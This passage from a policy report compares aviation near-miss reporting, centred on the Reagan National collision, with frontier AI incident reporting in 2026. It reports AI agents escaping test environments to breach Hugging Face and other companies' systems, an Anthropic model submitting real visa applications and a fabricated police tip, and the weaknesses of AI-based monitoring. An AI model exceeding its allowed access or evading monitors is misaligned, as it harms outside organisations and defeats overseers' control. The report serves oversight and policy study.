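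The figure of 15,214 covers every time an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That is about 13 a day, or one for every 62 airline flights. Most were probably not near misses. The radar data do not show whether one crew could see the other aircraft and was deliberately staying clear of it.

A smaller group of 85 came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These are separate from the 85 airline reports in the table, and the matching numbers are a coincidence. They amount to about two a month, or 0.009% of the 944,179 flights. (The NTSB's own table gives 0.004%, apparently an arithmetic error.) By another measure, 210 passes were within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Nearly all of these very close passes happened while the airliner was arriving.

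### Why the national pool missed the hazard

ASIAS, whose analysts had traced terrain alarms to badly set altitudes, is the main American pool of airline and government data. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines and 15 helicopter organisations. It could draw on hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, radar data from more than 120 million flights, and onboard data from more than 32 million.

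The FAA oversees the programme, but a contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details from the companies' data, combines and analyses the data, and gives participants the results. An executive board controlled access to the data. Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB could ask only about specific airline accidents, and it needed the board's approval to see the data and separate approval to publish them. In this case, the NTSB received only summaries of the voluntary reports from airline crews and controllers.

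Before the collision, ASIAS and the FAA's air traffic organisation were monitoring collision risk at airports across the country. Neither identified Reagan National as unusual. Airliners there received 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. That rate ranked the airport 114th out of 257.

This indicator did not cover the altitudes where the danger was greatest, because collision-avoidance systems stop giving instructions below 900 feet. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk near two bridges further from the airport but could not detect it closer in. Collision-avoidance systems still give simple traffic warnings at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them. The routine analyses also combined all traffic at each airport, which hid the conflicts with helicopters.

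Radar covered the gap, and ASIAS had access to the screened radar data, but its analysts did not routinely monitor them. They produced the counts of 15,214 and 85 in the days and weeks after the crash. Even then, the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026). The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so it was hard to compare airports or track one airport over time.

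Other organisations saw even less. PSA reviewed its own reports and the ASIAS results, which arrived three to six months late, but it had no access to the radar data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, so it did not know how often its crews flew too high on the routes. Radar tracks from 2024 and January 2025 show that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

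Helicopter operators usually did not know that they had triggered alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. It could not have learned this from its own records, so the case is small but direct evidence that sharing data works.

### The warnings from the tower

The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all of this information. Its screening software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 as possible risks. Staff reviewed them mainly for compliance with the rules, did not normally look up the voluntary reports, and classed none as a near-collision.

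Controllers at the airport had already identified the hazard themselves. In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, they set up a working group on helicopter traffic. The group proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay because of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not find any record of the group's requests or the replies.

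The group later used the encounters flagged by the software to identify three places with a higher risk of collision, including the point where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. The group asked the FAA to mark all three on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA's charting office refused because the term applied to movements on the ground and the chart specification did not allow for it. FAA rules also required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce a record of any for this chart.

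The FAA removed this part of Route 4 from the charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB.

### Did pooling fail, or did nobody have to act?

ASIAS was built to find hazards like this one but missed it, even though it held much of the relevant data. Its analysts had relied on an indicator that did not work near the ground, and nobody had asked them about helicopters. A lack of data was not the main problem, since the analysts could count the close passes within weeks once investigators asked. The Army's absence from ASIAS made things worse, because its flight data would have shown how often its crews exceeded the limit.

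The other reading is that pooling worked but nobody had a duty to act. This fits the tower better than it fits ASIAS. The controllers identified the exact location years in advance, partly from the FAA's automated data, but nobody with the power to move the route had to give them a reasoned answer. In Europe, an air traffic service that finds a risk in its reports must decide on a remedy, and the authority must check that remedy.

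A formal duty might not have been enough, though, because the FAA already had a duty to review the route every year and apparently neglected it. The agency also oversees the safety of the air traffic system it runs, so one part of the FAA would have had to enforce the duty against another. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* quotes board member Michael Graham on the air traffic organisation's data: "it sure doesn't seem like they were doing anything with it."

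The NTSB's probable cause statement supports parts of both readings. It includes the FAA's failure to review its routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. The second failure seems more serious, because a better analysis from ASIAS would have gone to the same organisation that had turned the controllers down. But an ASIAS count of 15,214 close passes near this one airport would have been harder to dismiss than a request from an informal group at its tower.

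Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The 85 airline reports about helicopters were among 16,116 reports about the airport, or one in 190, and the 90 mandatory reports were among 172,518. An analyst in 2024 would have had many other problems to consider, and without a standard measure could not have told whether helicopters were a bigger danger there than in other cities. The controllers' warnings are not a product of hindsight, because they singled out the location before the accident. One crash investigation cannot show how often ASIAS has found a hazard in time, so it is poor evidence about the value of pooling in general.

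### New secrecy rules and remaining hazards

The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them. It also wants the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved in a near-collision or trigger an alarm. Both proposals would give more people the information that only the FAA and ASIAS had before the collision.

The executive board of ASIAS has meanwhile become the US Aviation Safety Team, a body of government and industry representatives with one chair from each side. Under the process described in the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), participants submit possible hazards to a shared registry, the team checks them, and specialist groups develop remedies. This gives a hazard a clearer path from discovery to proposed remedy, but according to the notice, companies have wide discretion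 over whether to adopt the remedies because no regulation requires them to.

On 28 October 2026 the FAA published a final order that shields information shared through the team from public disclosure. According to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026), the order covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about whether participants have made recommended improvements. The public generally cannot obtain what participants outside the FAA submit voluntarily, even through a freedom of information request, and the protection can last indefinitely. The order does not protect information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse and some other misconduct. The FAA may release de-identified or combined data, for example to explain a change in the rules.

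The order may encourage companies to share more, but fear of disclosure does not explain why the warnings at Reagan National went unheeded. Airlines were already sharing their data, and the FAA had its own radar records. The order also covers information about which improvements companies have made, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether anyone acted on a warning. It should not prevent the FAA from publishing the database that the NTSB wants, because the radar data come from the FAA.

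Some hazards remained almost two years after the collision. In November 2026, the National Academies published *Aviation Safety in the National Capital Region* (2026), a study of the capital's airspace that Congress had requested. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports from the study committee's webinar that over four days that month, controllers at the airport did not assign altitudes to any helicopters, although the helicopter route chart states that they will. The committee had found the same lapse in recordings from the night of the collision and on an earlier visit to the tower.

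The FAA's helicopter chart also conflicts with its agreement with the Army. Since the accident, the FAA has put "should" before every altitude on the chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitudes optional. The agreement, which still dated from 2007 when the committee wrote its report, makes them compulsory unless a controller says otherwise.

The committee examined the controllers' work directly and found that they were leaving out altitudes. Controllers who consider this normal have little reason to report it, so a pool of voluntary reports might never reveal the problem.

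## Frontier AI incidents of 2026 and the reporting duties they tested

Radar recorded the close passes near Reagan National whether or not anyone reported them. AI developers also automatically keep transcripts of what their models did, but Anthropic learned only weeks or months later that its models had acted on real websites and systems outside the company. By then, the European Union and California required developers to report certain incidents. The cases that became public in 2026 show what those rules catch and miss, but not how common such incidents are, because they include only the ones that somebody found and disclosed.

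### What the laws require

The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* by its consequences. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

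The deadlines come from a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it must meet the Act's general reporting duty but has not committed to these deadlines.

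California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- **Stolen or altered models.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
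- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's closely but gives developers less time.

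| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Much the same as California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
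| Published | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly report by the new office |

These thresholds are much higher than those in European aviation. The captain in the hypothetical runway incursion had to report an event that hurt nobody, whereas most of the listed AI events involve harm that has already happened. The main exception is California's deception clause, which has several conditions.

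### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites.

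OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This difference is unsurprising given the wording of the two sets of rules. The European code requires signatories to report certain breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. In California, a model that breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone does not count as a loss of control, and the damage would have to be enormous to count as a catastrophe. Only California's deception clause seems like it could have applied, and it would have required evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

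Notifying the EU did not ensure that other developers would learn from the breach. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons by developers with the rest of the industry. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited, and they identified concrete improvements but left important questions open.

Other developers could read about the Hugging Face incident in the news. But if a company reported a less prominent incident only to the AI Office, its competitors might never hear of it, much as other airlines never heard of United's near miss in 1974.

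Disclosure can also depend on journalists. Google's Gemini model got into three real companies' websites during a security test in May 2026. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to a summary published alongside Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

### The visa applications

Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the 20 resulting visa applications as incomplete.

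The model sent one application in May and 19 in August, according to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department processed none of them, and the official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application.

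The State Department evidently did not trace the applications to an AI model on its own, since it learned about them from Anthropic. This is understandable, because the form was open to the public and an incomplete application would not look like an attack. But if somebody had noticed the first application in May, Anthropic might have corrected the test before the model sent another 19 in August.

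No reporting duty clearly applied, because nobody died or was injured and 20 unprocessed forms fall well short of serious harm to property. The case resembles the small hazards that people are asked to report under EU aviation law, because the same fault could have done real damage with a different form, such as one that took effect immediately.

### The false police tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of those pages had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank.

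Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. The company believes the model was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view could change.

The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective received it. Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ), nearly 12 weeks after the model had sent it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

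The police spam filter was the only safeguard known to have worked. A European aviation official scoring a comparable event would ask what else could have stopped it. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent time on a nonexistent witness or looked for someone who fitted the invented account. Neither state law would have required Anthropic to report the tip as it happened, and Bot Mutiny mentions no other law that required it.

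Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, then roughly one to two and a half weeks to tell the police. California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, starting when they discover it. Even if the law had covered the tip, it would have allowed Anthropic about as long as it took to tell the police, and it would not have limited the time before discovery. European aviation reporting deadlines also start at discovery, but a captain who crosses a stop line usually finds out within seconds.

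### Finding incidents in the transcripts

When an AI agent does something wrong, it does not normally report it to its developer, so someone has to find the event among a great many records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how difficult this was in four cases from the company's own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

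The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

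| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an outside system in a cybersecurity test | January 2026 | August |
| First visa application | May | Late September |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September |
| Another 19 visa applications | August | Late September |

The visa applications and the police tip came to light within weeks of that large search. The search was for events at least as serious as the first four, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the later discoveries as significantly less severe, so they do not contradict the search's result. But they do show how much the number of incidents depends on what a company is looking for. Aviation has the same difficulty with reports that depend on someone's judgement of danger, though thousands of people make that judgement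 in aviation, while only a few teams decide what an AI company searches for.

Anthropic appears so often in this account partly because it searched its records and published what it found. Another developer may appear less often because it had fewer incidents or because it searched less, and readers cannot tell which from public disclosures. EASA's favourable view of high report numbers applies partly to AI, but EASA also has accident figures that companies cannot easily hide.

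Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, though this is an estimate of what monitoring missed, not a count of incidents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests, because people cannot read so much data. If those systems share a blind spot, several companies could miss the same kind of incident.

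Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents also had a common cause. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a mistake in the set-up connected the models to the open internet although they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic could identify the link because all four cases were its own. But if a partner builds tests for several developers and each developer has one incident, each might reasonably treat its own as an isolated mistake. Someone with all the reports could see that they involved the same partner, provided the reports named it.

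### The October key practices

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. It contains ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It refers to advanced AI as "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's current term.

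Under the guidance, an agent causes a *control incident* if its "significant uninstructed actions" breach limits that its operator has set. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and they can be meant to keep the agent within its task or to preserve human oversight. An incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or use, even if it affects no one outside the company.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action. If an agent follows instructions that a hacker hid on a web page, the agencies do not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers, but a control incident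 could also consist of an unauthorised payment or message.

The breach of Hugging Face clearly fits this definition. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident too, since the model left its practice environment and entered a live government process. The police tip is a less certain case. The model broke none of Anthropic's explicit instructions, so to count the tip, an official would have to decide that the model broke an implicit limit and that one anonymous tip was significant.

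The agencies define a *control near miss* as an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose a monitoring system had detected the model looking for the real visa form and shut the model down before it reached the form. The company would have no applications to report, but it would know that its instructions had failed and that only the monitor had prevented a worse outcome.

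Aviation analysts separate near misses from other events by whether they did harm, whereas the agencies ask whether the agent actually compromised a limit. An aviation analyst would probably call the visa applications a near miss because the department processed none of them, but under the US guidance, they would be an incident. A count of AI near misses would therefore measure something different from a count of aviation near misses.

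The agencies have not described control incidents consistently either. In its announcement four days later, the NSA (2026) said they involve "significant actions with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under the guidance, however, an incident can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company. A developer that relied on the announcement might not report an agent that disabled its own monitoring but did nothing else, which is the sort of event a safety analyst would most want to know about.

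The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Companies can report incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. These reports are the clearest counterpart so far to aviation's voluntary reports, though they come from companies rather than individual engineers.

The guidance also recommends practices that would make the reports more useful. Companies should decide in advance what counts as an incident or a near miss and how to score its severity, and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. A police department that received an odd tip could use such a channel, but only if its staff could tell that the tip came from an AI model. Companies should also keep logs that can't be altered without detection, reconstruct what the agent did, look for the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.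 Airlines in the EU have similar duties, but an authority can require them to do more.

### The White House reporting process

On 9 October, Anthropic told the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, about the visa applications and other cases. The same day, the task force's leaders said that AI companies must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and called this "not optional".

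The task force's statement left out most of what a company would need to comply. As Curi and colleagues noted, it did not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or specify a penalty. It referred to a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading American developers, but the statement is not a law, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

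A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. According to Hoefer, the task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a person gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The key practices deal with agents that cross a boundary without being told to. The two channels would overlap, and a company might have to report the same incident to both under different definitions.

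The task force also differs sharply from ASRS, which became acceptable to pilots by keeping reports away from people who could punish them. One co-chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The task force expects companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement and says it will not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate remedies.

That may be the right way to treat a company that conceals a serious breach. The owners of the affected systems also have a strong claim to hear about it quickly, which voluntary reporting to a neutral body would not guarantee. But the same approach could discourage companies from reporting near misses, which outsiders are unlikely to discover. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying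 to prevent the next incident.

### Which parts of aviation reporting exist for AI

| In aviation | For frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reports of serious harm | In force in the EU and California; New York follows in January 2027 |
| Mandatory reports of near misses | Not required by these three laws, apart from some cases of deception |
| Voluntary reports of near misses | Companies can send them to three US agencies |
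| Confidential reports from individuals to a neutral body | California protects some employees who raise the alarm, but nothing works like ASRS |
| Standard categories for every report | The key practices define control incidents and near misses, but leave severity scores to future work |
| A duty to find a remedy, which an authority checks | The EU asks developers to report possible remedies, and the White House demands them |
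| One collection of reports that analysts can search | None |

The gap in near-miss reporting has narrowed since October, because US agencies now ask for these reports and have defined them, but companies may not send any. Pilots who report to NASA gain protection from FAA penalties, and European crews can face penalties for not reporting. A developer gets no such protection for voluntarily reporting a near miss to the NSA and faces no penalty for staying silent. GovAI and others have proposed ways to change this.

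The lack of a shared pool matters more for finding patterns. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms, the Philadelphia police about the tip and the White House about both. California's office will summarise only the incidents that meet its threshold, which excludes the Hugging Face one. An analyst studying whether agents at several companies tend to leave a test when part of it fails to load would have to rely mainly on news stories and company blog posts, which would not cover attempts that a monitor had blocked.

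More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's notice about the resulting report, says areas for future work include sharing incident information and deciding what developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users are each responsible for.

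## Proposals to copy aviation's reporting model for AI

Frontier developers have no shared collection of incident reports that analysts can search. Several people and organisations have proposed one, often with ASRS as a model. They mostly argue that because a feature helped pilots or doctors to report, it might help AI companies too. Such comparisons are a good way to find designs, but they cannot show that the designs will work for AI. No confidential reporting system for AI developers has yet published results that outsiders could check.

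### What other industries do

One comparison covers nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, picked industries with well-established reporting systems, read the research on them and on AI governance, and identified seven choices that the designer of a system has to make. They then classified real systems by those choices. In these terms, ASRS looks like this:

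| Choice | Main options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders; a company or a public body | Pilots and other aviation staff, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the danger developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
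| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and de-identified public records |

Wei and Heim found that few systems are designed for both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Mandatory reports therefore mostly concern serious harm, while reports of near misses tend to be voluntary. An industry that wants both kinds of report may need two systems.

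The wording of a reporting duty also matters. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Wei and Heim chose industries with strong systems, so their study cannot show how often such systems fail. They also acknowledge that they looked mainly at the United States and did not weigh costs against benefits. Their American focus leaves out the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory reports of near misses with limits on punishment.

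In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues used 21 studies of American reporting systems in public health, transport and digital security to identify five features that a designer should settle first: which events to report, how to keep the rules up to date, what penalties and legal protections apply, which reports are mandatory, and who can see the data. They then checked 11 existing systems for these features.

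One proposal would require the main developers to report a short list of severe events and let everyone else report voluntarily. A broader requirement could overwhelm a new agency with trivial reports before its staff had learned to handle them. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly started its Sentinel safety-monitoring programme with a narrow set of events and widened it later.

Gailmard and colleagues would also use existing channels where possible, so reports of faults in AI medical devices would go to the FDA. This saves money but could scatter reports about one model across several agencies. Cybersecurity already has this problem. Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Gailmard and colleagues suggest cross-referencing between agencies, though someone would have to do that work. They also accept that reports cannot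 be used to measure the size of a risk without data on how much people use each model, the same exposure problem that limits ASRS data.

Most of these ideas were already being discussed in 2024. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a Georgetown University brief, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports and having an independent agency investigate the most significant incidents. Dixon and Frase found only two databases at the time that were trying to collect AI incidents of every kind, and both relied on press coverage.

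### Designs for governments

The proposal closest to ASRS is *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. It asked Congress to set up a voluntary hub where companies, researchers and the public could report AI failures and dangerous capabilities. The hub would be at NIST, which sets standards but does not enforce them, just as NASA runs ASRS but does not enforce flying rules. Reporters could reveal their names to the hub's staff alone, and those who let others see a redacted version of their report would get better access to the data. The estimated cost was $10–25 million a year, compared with roughly $3 million that NASA pays its contractor to process ASRS reports.

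In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) recommends a mandatory system limited to national security threats. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

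This definition covers near misses without having to list them. If a developer's case claims that its model will not try to get past its operator's limits, and a monitor then blocks such an attempt, the developer must report it even though nobody was harmed, because the attempt weakens the claim. However, developers write the claims themselves. A vague claim is harder to weaken than a precise one, and reports will be hard to compare if each company makes different claims. Ortega's design also covers only publicly released models, and several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, though he says the design could extend to internal use.

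In a September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends amending existing US state and EU rules. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and the law would specify what data developers must keep. Developers would also have to plan how to fix what went wrong. Their fixes would be checked, and the lessons shared with the rest of the industry. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its source.

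Matias and Zhang (2026) think the focus on frontier developers is too narrow. They respond to New York's new law in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger of an agent built on it, and that regulators should look at how independently the agent acts, what tools it can use and where it operates. They cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The developer of such a model might never learn that it had been used this way, so a reporting duty that applied only to developers would miss the incident.

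These proposals differ most clearly on whether the law should require reports of near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, because overly broad reporting duties would produce too many reports and could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings.

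European aviation offers some evidence against this, since the number of reports there has risen even though reporting near misses is mandatory. But European crews have legal protection, and authorities have struggled to analyse all the reports they receive, so the Forum's worry about volume has some basis. The Forum's members would also have to comply with any new reporting duty, which gives them a reason to prefer voluntary reporting.

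### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face's systems weeks earlier.

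According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, SAFE's members would have to report incidents such as an AI system getting into another organisation's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses and keep evidence such as prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it had. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend shared controls.

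The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing an environment was simulated is no excuse for not reporting. This would cover Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which the models had been told they were in a simulation. It is less clear whether the draft would cover the visa applications and the police tip, because in both cases the model used a form open to the public.

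The draft names ASRS as an inspiration, but its deadlines look more like those of the EU's mandatory system:

| Step | SAFE draft | EU aviation rules |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Four business days, to SAFE | 72 hours to the employer, then 72 hours to the authority |
| Preliminary findings | 30 days, published where appropriate | 30 days, to the authority |
| Remedy | Update within 90 days | Final results within three months, in principle |

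SAFE members would also have to notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.

Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE would work like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), with the software that runs an agent serving as the flight recorder. But ASRS does not investigate, and flight recorders are used in accident investigations and in programmes such as ASIAS. This difference matters because companies would be asked to give SAFE detailed evidence about their own failures, while people who report to ASRS are asked for very little.

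SAFE is still a draft, listed as a current request for comments on the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance, and Google was also absent at its launch in July (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). A pool without them could still collect useful reports from companies that use their models, but it would miss what happens in their own tests.

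### Would ASRS's protection work for AI companies?

A pilot who reports an incident to NASA mainly fears a penalty from the FAA, and the FAA can promise not to impose one. An AI developer that reports an incident could also face lawsuits from people its model harmed, action by regulators in several jurisdictions, and the loss of secrets or customers to rivals. An agency can waive only its own penalties. Limiting lawsuits would require legislation, and no law can stop customers from switching to another company.

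Gailmard and colleagues list ASRS as shielding reporters from civil liability, but the FAA's two promises bind only the FAA. Pilots who file reports are protected from private lawsuits mostly because NASA does not keep their names. An AI developer could not count on anonymity, because analysts would need its logs, and with so few developers, the details of an incident might reveal which one was involved.

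The FAA's waiver is also designed for individual reporters. A company that runs millions of agents could lose its eligibility with its first violation because of the waiver's five-year limit on repeat violations. A regulator that dropped this limit for companies would remove its main check on repeat offenders.

There is still a good case for a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they report. Wei and Heim write that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured individual doctors' stated intentions, so it is only weak evidence about companies. Companies that expect to be sued may also keep fewer internal records, which would leave investigators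 with less evidence.

Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies that report promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also supports protection from liability. It suggests another incentive, a refundable bond that developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. A bond rewards reporting without excusing the conduct reported, though the sum would have to be large to matter to a frontier developer.

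The main objection is that a safe harbour would weaken accountability, which has its own benefits. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices. Companies might also report mainly to gain protection. The FAA made a similar complaint about airline pilots in 1979.

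A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Reynard considered the FAA's ban on using the reports more essential than its waiver of penalties. An AI regulator could promise not to use a near-miss report against the company that filed it, while remaining free to act on what it learned elsewhere. Like ASRS, it could exclude cases of actual harm. The promise would then cover a blocked attempt to leave a test, but not the breach of Hugging Face. The public would give up little, because the regulator might never hear of the blocked attempt without this protection.

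Even this could cause disputes if the ban extended to information derived from a report, as the FAA's does, because a company could argue that almost anything a regulator found later came from its report. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which seems right because nobody has tested one with AI developers.

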